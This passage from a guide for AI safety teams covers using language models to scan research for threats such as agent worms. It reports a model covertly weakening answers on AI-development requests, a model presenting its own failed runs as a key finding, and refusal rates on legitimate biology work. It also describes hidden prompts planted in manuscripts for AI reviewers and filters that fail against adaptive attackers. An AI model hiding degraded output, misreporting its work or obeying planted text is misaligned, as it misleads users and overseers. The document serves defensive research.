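Intelligence agencies have published little about how they use language models for this work, so the recent evidence comes mainly from academics. In *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026) found early signs of new combinations of existing technologies in the language of patents, sometimes decades before inventors made them. This approach could suit safety work, because many threats, such as agent worms, also combine familiar parts. But patents are a poor place to look for attacks, and a team can't work out when to act from a signal that appears decades early.

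Language models could also make the counts more reliable. Porter and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on how they group different wordings of the same term. If the scout already matches each paper to the closest entry in the threat model, it can count papers per entry each month, regardless of wording. Probasco and Schoeberl suggest using a model to summarise each cluster before experts see it.

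### Georgy Flyorov and the missing fission papers

All these methods look for papers that exist. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov learned something important from papers that didn't.

Scientists announced nuclear fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, in early 1939, and roughly a hundred papers on it appeared within a year. In 1940, Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force near Voronezh, Flyorov went to a university library to see how physicists abroad had responded to the report. He found no responses, and he noticed that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

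Flyorov concluded that American fission research had become secret, probably because the Americans were trying to build a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. American physicists had indeed begun withholding fission papers in 1940 to keep them from Germany. But Soviet spies had already obtained British documents about a bomb, so it is hard to say how much his letter changed.

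A scout that scores documents could not have made this inference, because it can only score papers that have been published. If every fission paper disappeared, the scout would fill its weekly list with other subjects. Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped because he knew who worked on fission and how much they usually published.

To do the same, a scout needs a record of expected output, such as how many papers each major laboratory usually publishes per quarter on each important topic. It can then calculate how likely the latest count would be if nothing had changed. If papers appear independently at a steady average rate of *m* per quarter, the chance of seeing none is *e*^(−*m*). The table applies this assumption (a Poisson distribution) to three invented laboratories.

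| Laboratory | Usual papers per quarter | Papers this quarter | Chance of so few if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 37% |
| B | 4 | 0 | 1.8% |
| C | 12 | 4 | 0.8% |

Laboratory C is still publishing, but its drop in output is the strongest evidence of a change. Laboratory A's lack of papers is almost no evidence of a change until it has lasted about three quarters, when the probability of a gap that long occurring by chance falls to 5%.

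A team that watches many laboratories will still see false alarms. If it tracks 200 combinations of laboratory and topic like B's, about four will have no papers each quarter by chance. Papers also cluster around conference deadlines, which makes quiet quarters more common than the formula suggests. It is therefore better to compare each quarter with the same quarter in earlier years.

Even a real drop can have an innocent cause. The researchers may have changed jobs, finished the project or started using a different term for it. The scout may also have lost access to a source, which the team should check first. The team can then compare the drop with the laboratory's output on other topics. Javier and colleagues measure a group's focus by dividing the topic's share of the group's papers by its share of everyone's papers. If 6% of a laboratory's papers concern agent security, compared with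 2% of all papers, its focus is 3. If its focus falls toward zero while its total output holds steady, the laboratory has probably moved away from the topic or stopped publishing on it. If its total output falls too, the cause may have nothing to do with agents.

The team can't infer what a laboratory has found from its silence, so silence alone shouldn't justify adding a new threat to the threat model. It can justify asking the laboratory directly, checking its job advertisements and system cards, and noting in the relevant entry that the public evidence may be out of date.

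A team can test whether its scout detects when a laboratory stops publishing on a topic by secretly removing one laboratory's papers on one topic from the incoming feed for a quarter. The scout fails the test if nobody receives an alert or asks where the papers went.

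## Reading and summarising the papers that pass

A person can learn what each remaining paper is about from the scout's short summary, but a threat model needs more detail, because an attack that works on one system can fail on another.

For a paper on agent worms, the claim might be that a worm spread from one agent to the next. The team also needs to know which model was tested and in which software, what the attacker knew and could change, how many attempts succeeded out of how many, and what the researchers left untested. If the record omits the model and software, the team can't tell whether the result applies to its own agents.

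### How well models extract details

The most detailed evidence on this step comes from AgentSLR, an automated system for reviewing research on infectious diseases. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) compared its output with that of the Pathogen Epidemiology Review Group, whose experts review papers on diseases that could cause epidemics. The developers matched 16,248 articles to the experts' screening decisions. For four diseases (Ebola, Lassa, SARS and Zika), they also had details recorded by the experts, including 3,808 figures such as death rates and incubation periods.

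They tested five models: GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the experts recorded two outbreaks in a paper and the model recorded five, including those two. Precision is 2/5, or 0.4, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57. A model can't get a high F1 by recording every possible item or only the most obvious one.

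The developers gave each model one score for detecting that a paper contained a type of data and another for recording the details correctly. The table gives the range of each score across the five models.

| Type of data | Noticing it is there (F1) | Recording the details (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Figures such as death rates | 0.60–0.72 | 0.50–0.59 |
| Mathematical models of how a disease spreads | 0.87–0.93 | 0.65–0.68 |
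| Outbreaks (Lassa and Zika only) | 0.61–0.68 | 0.75–0.84 |
| Average | 0.72–0.80 | 0.61–0.67 |

No model averaged above 0.67 on the details. With equal precision and recall, a score of 0.67 would mean that a third of what the model recorded was wrong and that it missed a third of what the experts recorded. Outbreaks were the exception. The models recorded their details fairly well but often misjudged which papers described an outbreak.

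Attack success rates probably cause similar trouble, because papers also split them by model, attacker and defence. A scout may correctly tag a paper as reporting a success rate but then copy the rate for the wrong model. All five models have newer successors that may do better, but a team would have to test them on its own papers.

Six epidemiologists also reviewed samples of gpt-oss-120b's output. They judged 77–83% of the details accurate, but only 40% of the disease models it flagged were relevant. On a scale from 1 (incompetent) to 7 (able to work alone), their average ratings ranged from 2.8 to 4.2, depending on the type of data. gpt-oss-120b repeatedly mistook findings that a paper cited from earlier work for the paper's own. In a threat model, that mistake could make ten papers citing the same attack look like ten demonstrations of it.

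Reading the full text of every paper, instead of filtering by abstract first, raised AgentSLR's recall from 81% to 89%. It also raised the running time from about 4 hours to almost 10 and the cost of converting the files from $37 to $303. A safety team can avoid most of that cost by reading the full text of only the few dozen papers that pass its filters each week.

### When a model refuses to read a paper

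AgentSLR's developers also tried to test Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but got refusals. They had the same problem with every Claude model above version 4.0, and they blame filters that react to epidemiological terms.

Refusals are likely to affect the papers a safety team most needs. A paper on making a virus spread more easily, or on a worm that steals passwords, contains the words that safeguards screen for, whatever the reader intends. If the scout counts a refusal as a judgement that the paper is irrelevant, it discards the paper, and the threat looks less active than it is.

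Refusals are common in biology. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research, and refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, which can block a request before the model starts to reason about it. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the tasks and the model declined 4%. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often than a second set with hidden hazards, probably because the legitimate ones used more words like "pathogen".

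How often a model refuses depends heavily on the provider. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent the same 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Both benchmarks tested laboratory-style analysis or design, so refusals may be rarer when a model only has to summarise a paper.

Refusals still happen. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a request to research and summarise how saponin, a plant compound, breaks open mammalian cells in clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models completed the task, and a molecular biologist gave the two best reports, from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 85%. This was one prompt with one judge, but the task closely resembles what a scout does.

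A safeguard can also affect a summary without causing a refusal. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered questions the safeguards flagged. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put this at under 5% of sessions on average, but the share could be far higher for a team that reads mostly about pathogens. Anthropic later revised its biology filter's rules to allow more harmless uses. Even then, Fable 5 passed work on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*.

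Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about developing frontier AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It soon apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, according to Willison (2026). A safety team reads many papers on how to build and train AI models, so a hidden safeguard like this could weaken its summaries without leaving any trace in the log.

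Weidener and colleagues also found that half of the 18 frontier models they compared sometimes hedged and gave only partial help on the riskiest prompts. A scout that looks only for refusals would count those answers as complete.

### Logging refusals as unread papers

The scout should record what happened to each paper separately from any judgment about the paper.

| What happened | Status in the log | Next step |
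|---|---|---|
| The chosen model filled in every field | Read, with the model's name and version | None |
| A substitute model answered | Read by a substitute | Recheck if the paper concerns a severe threat |
| The model left fields empty or answered vaguely | Partly read | A person fills the gaps |
| The filter or the model refused | Unread: refused | Another model, then a person |
| The request failed or returned nothing | Unread: fault | Run it again |

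A program can detect most filter refusals. Wintermute and colleagues identified them by a stop reason of "refusal" from Anthropic and by fixed phrases from OpenAI and xAI, such as "Content violates usage guidelines". Providers can change these markers, so the scout should also treat a paper as unread when it can't parse the model's answer. A model that declines in its own words may leave no marker, and Wintermute and colleagues used a second model to find those cases.

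The team should count refusals separately for each threat. Suppose 60 papers pass the filters in a week, 12 of them about biological misuse, and the model refuses to summarise five of those 12 but summarises all the others. The overall refusal rate is 8%, but the team is missing summaries of 42% of the papers on biological misuse.

The team can test for refusals by sending the scout 20 papers that are already in the threat model, chosen from the most hazardous subjects, and counting how many the scout refuses to read. Refusals vary between runs, so the team should repeat the test, especially after a provider updates a model or its safeguards.

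Some providers loosen restrictions for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a similar arrangement for its mainline models. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

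A safety team that works on these threats should apply early, since approval may take time and isn't guaranteed. It also needs a fallback, such as a model it runs on its own computers or a person who reads the refused papers. AgentSLR's developers recommend models with downloadable weights partly because a team can keep the same version for years, and no provider can change the filters overnight.

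### Summaries that claim too much

A model that reads the paper may still summarise it too broadly. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

- A statement about the people or things studied becomes a statement about a whole category.
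- A result in the past tense becomes a general truth in the present tense.
- A finding becomes a recommendation.

Three of the newer models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, broadened conclusions in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models did this least often. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts.

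Asking ChatGPT-4o for accuracy made its summaries worse. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them after a simple request, and 80 after a request to avoid inaccuracies. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model's wording least random, cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a temperature of 0.7.

Peters and Chin-Yee counted a switch to the present tense even when the evidence justified it, so some of these changes are harmless. They tested the newest of these models in March 2025, and later models may behave differently.

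Relying on abstracts can make a model overstate a paper's findings. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a language model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study used only one model and one publisher's journals, but the result makes sense because researchers tend to put their doubts in the discussion.

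Telling a model to be careful about the strength of evidence can make it too cautious. *CalBrief* (2026), a pilot benchmark built from 16 sets of papers, found that this happened systematically when models were given an explicit policy for matching conclusions to the evidence. A safety team would then read that every attack is "preliminary", which wouldn't help it decide which attacks to act on. It is probably safer to have the model copy out the conditions and let a person judge how strong the result is.

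Models can also misjudge which result matters. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested leading models on its own staff's work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In general, the models did worse on tasks that involve judgment than on clearly defined ones such as coding. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

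The most important finding for a threat model may be a single line about a defence that failed in a side experiment. The scout should therefore look for each listed defence by name, as well as for the main result.

### From an abstract to a threat entry

The invented example below follows one paper about a filter that checks messages between agents. The team already lists such a filter as a defence against worms.

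| Stage | What it contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full paper | The filter stopped 470 of 500 attacks (94%) by people who didn't know about it. When attackers could test their messages against it first, it stopped 19 of 60 (32%). All agents ran on two small open models. | Nothing |
| Abstract | "Our filter stopped 94% of 500 attacks on agents running two small open models. The attackers were unaware of the filter." | The test with prepared attackers |
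| Summary | "Message filters stop 94% of attacks on AI agents." | The models, and the attackers' ignorance of the filter |
| Threat entry | "Defence: message filter, 94% effective. No further action needed." | Any sign that the figure depends on conditions |

The summary leaves out the most important condition, since a real attacker may well know about the filter. It also generalises from one filter to filters in general and presents a past result as a current fact. The person who updates the entry then adds a recommendation that the researchers did not make. Restoring the abstract's wording would fix only part of this, because the 32% figure is in the full paper but not the abstract.

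A better entry would read: "The filter stopped 94% of attacks by people unaware of it, but 32% when attackers could test against it. It was tested only on small open models, not ours." This is barely longer and gives the team a reason to test its own filter against prepared attackers.

The team can measure how often its scout leaves out conditions by picking 20 summaries at random and having someone mark every condition in the full papers that could change a decision. The share of those conditions that appear in the summaries is more useful than a general rating of the summaries' quality.

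### An extraction form

A missing condition is easier to see in a form with separate fields than in a paragraph. Each entry should cite the passage it is based on, so a person can check it in a minute. The model should write "not stated" when it finds nothing, because a blank could also mean it skipped the field.

A program can confirm that a quoted passage exists, as OpenNovelty does, but the passage may still not support the claim. A person should therefore read the passages behind any entry that would change the threat model.

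The passages also have to be visible on the page, because some papers have contained hidden text addressed to AI readers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) discusses 18 such manuscripts. Ordinary file conversion can preserve this text. AgentSLR instead turns each page into an image and reads the words from the image, which should remove white text on a white background. The team can also compare the image's text with the file's text and send any paper with unexplained differences to a person. The model that reads papers should not be able to change the threat model or send messages, in case a hidden instruction still reaches it.

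The sample below covers the paper on message filters.

| Field | Sample entry | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A message filter stopped most attacks between agents | Abstract, first sentence |
| New result or cited from earlier work? | New | Section 5, first paragraph |
| System tested | Agents running two small open models | Section 4, second paragraph |
| Conditions | Attackers didn't know about the filter | Section 4, fourth paragraph |
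| Size of effect | 470 of 500 attacks stopped (94%) | Main results table, first row |
| Limits | 19 of 60 stopped (32%) when attackers could test messages first | Section 6, third paragraph |
| Listed defence affected | Message filter between agents | Section 6, third paragraph |
| Read by | Model name and version; full text; no refusal | Scout's log |
| Checked by | Name of a person, and the date | Passages opened: all |

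## Getting a warning acted on: horizon scanning in biosecurity

A completed extraction form has no effect until someone with authority over a defence reads it and makes a decision. Public health agencies have worked for decades on getting warnings read and acted on. Canada's experience with this during COVID-19 is unusually well documented because both an independent panel and the country's Auditor General investigated.

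Horizon scanning often starts informally. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025), managers and experts in most organisations follow the news and judge which events could disrupt their work. Some organisations set up a dedicated function that publishes regular reports or raises issues as they arise. Canada's system does both, but it is mainly meant to raise issues quickly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, publishes a slower, regular report on AI and biology.

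### How GPHIN filters the news

The Public Health Agency of Canada runs the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which searches the world's news for health threats. It covers nine languages, counting traditional and simplified Chinese separately, and looks for chemical and radiation accidents as well as disease. The idea dates from 1994, when an official in Ottawa followed a plague outbreak in Surat, India, and saw the need for a faster warning system.

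The technology chapter of the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021) describes how the system filters news. About 7,000 articles enter it each day, most from Factiva, a commercial news service. Software groups near-identical articles, sorts them by topic, translates them and gives each a relevance score based on keywords and topic. The scoring allows for loose uses of language, so a story about "Bieber Fever" along a concert tour doesn't count as an outbreak.

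The system then publishes high-scoring articles to a database, discards low-scoring ones and sends the rest to analysts. The panel gives no cut-off scores. The table below shows typical volumes before COVID-19, with additional figures from the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021) and the Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2021).

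| Stage | Volume |
|---|---|
| Articles collected | About 7,000 a day |
| Articles that analysts review | About 3,500 a day |
| Articles in the database | 1,000–1,500 a day |
| Articles in the Daily Report | 5–10 a day |
| Alerts, 2015 to 2018 | 21–61 a year |

Under this rule, analysts spend their time on the articles that the software classifies with the least confidence. The panel didn't report how many relevant articles the filter discards. It noted that past evaluations of the agency's surveillance systems seemed to rely mainly on self-assessment. The analysts' own labels train the filter, and one expert told the panel that the labelling needed clearer documentation. The agency had also installed none of the hundreds of fixes and improvements that the system's developers had made since autumn 2018.

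### From a signal to a risk rating

When analysts find something serious, they can propose an alert, which is an email with a link to a single article. Under procedures the agency introduced in 2020, they consider whether the event is unusual, serious and likely to spread across borders, and whether the source is credible. In November 2020, alerts went to 982 people, more than half of them outside Canada. The Daily Report went to just under 500, all in Canada.

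Alerts had almost stopped before the pandemic. The agency issued only one in 2019, after it began requiring senior managers to approve them. The Auditor General dates that change to 2018, while the panel dates it to early 2019. The panel found no written record of who had asked for it or why. Some senior leaders had worried that readers would mistake alerts for official Canadian positions on events abroad. Some managers who oversaw GPHIN couldn't say what alerts were for.

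| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | At 10:30 pm, the analyst on duty finds news of a pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan |
| 31 December | The Daily Report carries the news to Canadian officials |
| 1 January 2020 | Shortly after 9 am, the agency's president and chief public health officer receive a special report and act on it |
| 15 January | The agency activates its emergency plan, and the related guidance calls for an assessment of pandemic risk |
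| 25 January | Canada announces its first confirmed case |
| 28 February | The World Health Organization (WHO) raises its assessment of the global risk to very high |
| 12 March | Provincial and territorial officials call for aggressive measures; Canada has 138 confirmed cases |
| 16 March | The agency rates the risk to the Canadian public as high; Canada has 401 confirmed cases |

The news took about a day and a half to reach the agency's leaders, and the high rating came 75 days after that. Part of this gap reflects a real change in the risk, since Canada had no confirmed cases until late January. But the rating stayed low for more than two weeks after the WHO described the global risk as very high.

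The independent panel saw no evidence that GPHIN could have detected the outbreak earlier. Two other systems, BlueDot and ProMED, detected it on the same day, and GPHIN's analysts found no earlier sign when they searched their data from the previous months. A better filter would therefore probably have gained Canada little time. However, the panel also concluded that GPHIN was poorly linked to risk assessment, the step in which experts work out how an event could affect the population and what to do about it.

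The problem arose partly because the agency assigned risk assessments to teams according to the disease or how it spreads. No team was clearly responsible for a disease of unknown origin, and the panel warned that this could waste critical time. An on-call medical officer had once covered such cases, but the agency no longer had that programme.

The Auditor General criticised the assessments themselves. The agency's guidance called for experts to judge whether the disease could become a pandemic and what would happen if it reached Canada. Instead, the agency produced five rapid assessments of the risk at the time, using a method still being piloted. The first four rated the impact as low. Even if these ratings were accurate when made, they gave officials little help in preparing for the following month. The minutes of the agency's two main pandemic committees contain little discussion of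 the low rating.

The Auditor General also found that the agency never issued an alert about the virus, although its criteria for alerts covered unusual events with the potential for serious impact or spread. Officials replied that other sources had already shared the news by the end of December, and they confirmed that the analysts hadn't proposed an alert. Its absence probably made little difference inside Canada, where the Daily Report carried the news. Subscribers abroad didn't receive that report, so unless they searched GPHIN's database, they had to rely on other systems.

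Neither investigation shows that an earlier high rating would have changed Canada's response. The agency activated its emergency plan in January while it still rated the risk as low.

The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Evaluation of the Emergency Preparedness and Response Program (2019-2020 to 2023-2024)* (2025) reports that a new centre has coordinated risk assessment since April 2022. Expert teams enter possible threats and initial assessments into a shared system, and the centre compiles a weekly report with each threat's status, actions taken and next steps. By March 2024, it had produced 93 weekly reports and 14 risk assessments.

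GPHIN also sent all its notifications on time in 2023–24, but that doesn't show whether anyone acted on them. During the 2023 wildfires, it was still unclear at first who should lead. The Public Health Agency leads on natural events and Health Canada, a separate department, leads on chemical ones, and wildfires count as both because of the smoke.

### What experts add to NTI's scans

GPHIN looks for events that have already begun, whereas NTI tries to anticipate what AI will make possible in biology over the next three years. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans* come out every six months and combine published material with expert advice. A working group then comments on the draft and points out gaps. Each of these can reveal something that a filter for research papers would miss.

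| Layer | What it can catch |
|---|---|
| Literature, model evaluations and industry reports | A capability that appears in a product launch before any paper describes it |
| Advice from about 10 to 20 experts | Unpublished knowledge, practical obstacles and disagreement about what a result means |
| Some of the same experts each time | A change of opinion since the last scan, or an expected development that never came |
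| Working-group review | A subject missing from the whole draft |

The last of these resembles what happened in CSET's experiment, where experts noticed that large language models were missing from the list.

Teran drew on 21 experts for *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* and recorded where they disagreed. Some considered AI models trained on DNA, such as Evo, revolutionary, while others found them underwhelming. Evo's developers had used it to design 302 new versions of a virus that infects bacteria, 16 of which were viable. A scout could extract both numbers correctly without telling its readers that specialists disagreed about their importance.

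This method is slow. NTI consulted the experts in late 2025 and published the scan in March 2026, and a safety team might have needed to change a defence before then. The reviewers may also share the experts' assumptions, since the working group belongs to the AIxBio Global Forum, which also oversees the scan. A team that copies the method should include at least one reviewer from another field.

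### Automating parts of a scan

Automated tools could shorten the search, but horizon scanning is harder to automate than an ordinary literature review. AgentSLR, for example, reviews research on diseases already named. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025), which concerns scanning for new health technologies, notes that horizon scans often search beyond what people already know. Early signs tend to appear in news and other informal sources. Some tools for searching these sources can't combine terms with AND or OR, so people have to run many separate searches.

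The paper describes open-source tools meant to support every step of a scan. The developers were still building and validating the tools, so the paper is better evidence of where scanners need help than of how well automation works. The modular design is worth copying because it lets a team test or replace one step without rebuilding the rest. GPHIN's review panel recommended the same approach for the system's next major upgrade.

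Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, provide more figures. They looked for signs of dual-use research, which could serve harmful as well as beneficial purposes, in 52,713 papers from bioRxiv, a public server for biology preprints. They used only titles and abstracts. The method had two stages:

- A keyword filter kept 2,361 papers (4.5%) that contained terms from official control lists and policies, such as the names of dangerous pathogens.
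- GPT-4.1 scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the research could make a disease harder to treat. It did this three times, with the criteria in a different order each time.

The researchers flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on any criterion. A flag means that the abstract contains relevant information, not that the research is dangerous. Nobody has compared the flags with expert judgments on a large scale, so the false positive and false negative rates are unknown.

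The study measured how consistently GPT-4.1 scored the same paper across repeated runs, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when the runs agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The usual minimum is 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. The model's values ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80, and only eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67. It was least consistent in judging whether an abstract revealed ways to make or obtain a dangerous agent, which is among the things a biosecurity team would most want to know.

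Changing the model also had a large effect on scores. Papers that passed the keyword filter scored an average of 1.16 with GPT-4.1 and 0.19 with gpt-oss-120b. A cut-off of 3 therefore isn't equivalent for the two models, and a team that switches models needs to choose its cut-off again.

Sharma and colleagues also came close to running a discard sample test. They took 500 random papers that the keyword filter had rejected and had a model score them. The average was only 0.02, which is reassuring, but an average can hide the few papers that matter. Over 500 papers and 17 criteria, it adds up to 170 points:

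0.02 × 500 × 17 = 170

That could mean more than 50 papers with a score of 3 on one criterion, or none. If there were five, or 1% of the sample, the same rate among all 50,352 rejected papers would mean that the keyword filter had lost about 500 papers worth flagging. At the rate seen in the first 1,000, the method would flag about 550 of the 2,361 papers the filter kept, so the filter would have lost nearly half of the papers worth flagging.

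Sharma and colleagues note that AI-designed proteins can fall outside rules that focus on particular pathogens and toxins, so keywords taken from those rules may miss them. They plan to replace the keywords with embeddings.

Their method also doesn't cover what happens after something is flagged. They suggest that biosafety committees at research institutions could use such tools to decide which submissions experts should examine first, which would give each flag a recipient.

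### Checking whether past scans were right

The most direct way to judge a horizon scan is to count later how many of the issues it named came about. Teran's scan can be judged this way because it dates its predictions. For the next 6 to 18 months, it expected systems that design proteins, have them made and tested automatically, and use the results to improve the next design. A reader can check whether such systems now exist. It also expected "significant improvements" in how AI agents use biological tools, which is much harder to check because people can disagree about what counts as significant.

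A safety team should word its own predictions so that two people would agree on whether they came true. "By June 2027, researchers will show a worm spreading among agents from three companies" is specific enough for that, while "Agent worms will become more serious" is not.

If a scan listed 20 issues and 12 came about, its precision is 60%. To estimate recall, someone who hasn't read the scan lists the developments that turned out to matter. If that list has 30 items and the scan included 12 of them, recall is 40%. The team should also ask how many of the 12 a person could have predicted by assuming current trends would continue. If a person could have predicted nine that way, the scan added only three.

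If a warning leads the team to fix a weakness before anyone exploits it, the predicted attack may never happen, and the warning will look wrong. The team should therefore record which warnings led to action and count those separately.

GPHIN's analysts searched old data for missed signs of COVID-19. A safety team can run a similar check after any incident to find out whether its scout failed to collect the relevant paper, discarded it, or passed it to someone who didn't act on it. Each failure needs a different fix, and only the first two fixes involve the scout.

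### What a safety team can copy

Canada's experience suggests that every serious warning needs a named recipient. If a warning goes to a mailing list, each reader can assume that someone else will deal with it. A team can name one person for each defence, plus one for warnings that don't fit any entry in the threat model. Without that extra person, no one could be responsible for an unfamiliar threat, as happened in Canada with diseases of unknown origin.

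The recipient should assess current and future risk separately. An attack that can't affect the team's systems today may become serious after a planned product launch. The recipient should also have to reply by a deadline, even if only to say that no action is necessary. GPHIN didn't send recipients direct updates on its alerts, and the panel recommended that information flow both ways between GPHIN's analysts and the people who assess risk.

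The invented record below follows the paper on message filters from the previous section.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Warning | The filter stopped only 32% of attacks when attackers could test against it |
| Recipient | The engineer responsible for our message filter |
| Answer due | Within five working days |
| Risk now | Low: our agents don't exchange messages with outside agents |
| Risk later | High: customers will be able to connect their own agents from March |
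| Decision | Test our filter against prepared attackers before March |
| Reopen if | The launch date moves forward, or another group reports a stronger attack |
| Reply to the person who sent it | Sent, with the date |

The person who reads the scout's output should be able to send a warning without senior approval. Canadian alerts fell after the approval rule changed. The rule may not have caused the fall, but an extra approval step gives people another reason to stay silent. Senior managers can still decide what to do about the warning.

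Other parts of the Canadian system don't carry over as easily. The Public Health Agency had 82 surveillance systems and needed an office to coordinate risk assessment, whereas a small safety team may need only one person with a list. Most experts who spoke to the panel preferred some false alarms to a missed pandemic. A safety team can accept false alarms in its reading list, but if engineers must reply to every warning, too many false alarms will lead to careless replies. The team should require replies only to warnings that a person has checked.

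Under international rules, the WHO can ask a country to verify an unofficial report of an outbreak. A safety team usually can't require another company to confirm a finding, but it can often try a published attack on its own systems.

Outbreaks tend to generate more news as they spread, so a system that misses the first article may catch a later one. But a paper on a new attack may appear only once, so a recipient who forgets to answer the warning may never get another.

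A team can test the route with a drill. One manager sends a realistic warning through the usual channel and records how long people take to open it, assess the risk and decide what to do. The manager ends the drill before anyone changes a live defence. A second drill should use a threat that fits no existing entry, to see whether anyone takes responsibility for it.

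## Judging concurrent work that seems to validate a design

A digest may include concurrent work, which is similar research that others published at about the same time as the team developed its own design. The scout may summarize such a paper as "independent validation of our message filter". Because this looks like good news and requires no action, the team may accept it without opening the paper.

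### Three meanings of "validates"

If a team uses a filter to check messages between its AI agents, a paper about a similar filter may show that other people had the same idea, built it, or tested it against a capable opponent. Only the test is direct evidence of whether the defence works.

| What the other group did | What the team learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed a filter between agents | The idea occurred to someone else | Whether it is practical and whether it stops attacks |
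| Built one and ran it on ordinary messages | It is practical, at a certain cost and speed | Whether it stops attacks |
| Let skilled attackers study it and try to get past it | How well it resists those attackers | Whether the team's own version does as well |

Many papers fall between the last two rows because the researchers test their defence only against existing attacks. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that a defence paper often claims that a method withstands every attack its researchers tried, a claim that a later attack can overturn. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that many published defences failed under stronger testing.

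The scoring can also mislead, even when the attacks are strong. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), the same attack, prompts, defence and judge produced a significant benefit in three of four cases or in none, depending only on what text the defence could read during scoring.

A scout should therefore avoid the word "validates" and say which row of the table applies. "Another group built a similar filter but did not attack it" is as short as the original line and much harder to misread.

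### How much three favourable papers should count

Suppose the team thinks its filter has a 50% chance of working, and three papers then report that similar filters succeeded. The numbers below are invented, but the method works for any numbers.

Assume that papers report success 70% of the time if this kind of defence works, and 40% of the time if it doesn't, because weak tests miss many failures. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, is easiest to use with odds:

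odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the defence works / chance of the evidence if it doesn't)

A 50% belief means odds of 1. One favourable paper multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. Three independent papers multiply them by 1.75 × 1.75 × 1.75, or about 5.36. To turn odds back into a probability, we divide them by themselves plus one:

5.36 / 6.36 = 84%

This assumes the team sees favourable and critical papers equally often. Suppose instead that the scout forwards 90% of favourable papers but only 30% of critical ones, perhaps because the team described its interests as "work that supports message filters". For every 100 papers published, the digest would contain the following.

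| | If the defence works | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable papers published | 70 | 40 |
| Favourable papers in the digest (90%) | 63 | 36 |
| Critical papers published | 30 | 60 |
| Critical papers in the digest (30%) | 9 | 18 |
| All papers in the digest | 72 | 54 |
| Favourable share of the digest | 63/72 = 87.5% | 36/54 = 66.7% |

Even if the defence doesn't work, two thirds of what the team reads is favourable. Each favourable paper now multiplies the odds by only 0.875/0.667, or 1.3125. Three of them multiply the odds by 1.3125 × 1.3125 × 1.3125, or about 2.26:

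2.26 / 3.26 = 69%

Finally, suppose that all three papers used the same benchmark, a fixed set of test attacks. If the benchmark is too easy, all three results are wrong for the same reason, so the team should count them as roughly one paper:

1.3125 / 2.3125 = 57%

The same three papers therefore justify a belief of 84% or 57%, depending on how they reached the team and what they have in common. If they share only some of their data, the justified belief is between 57% and 69%.

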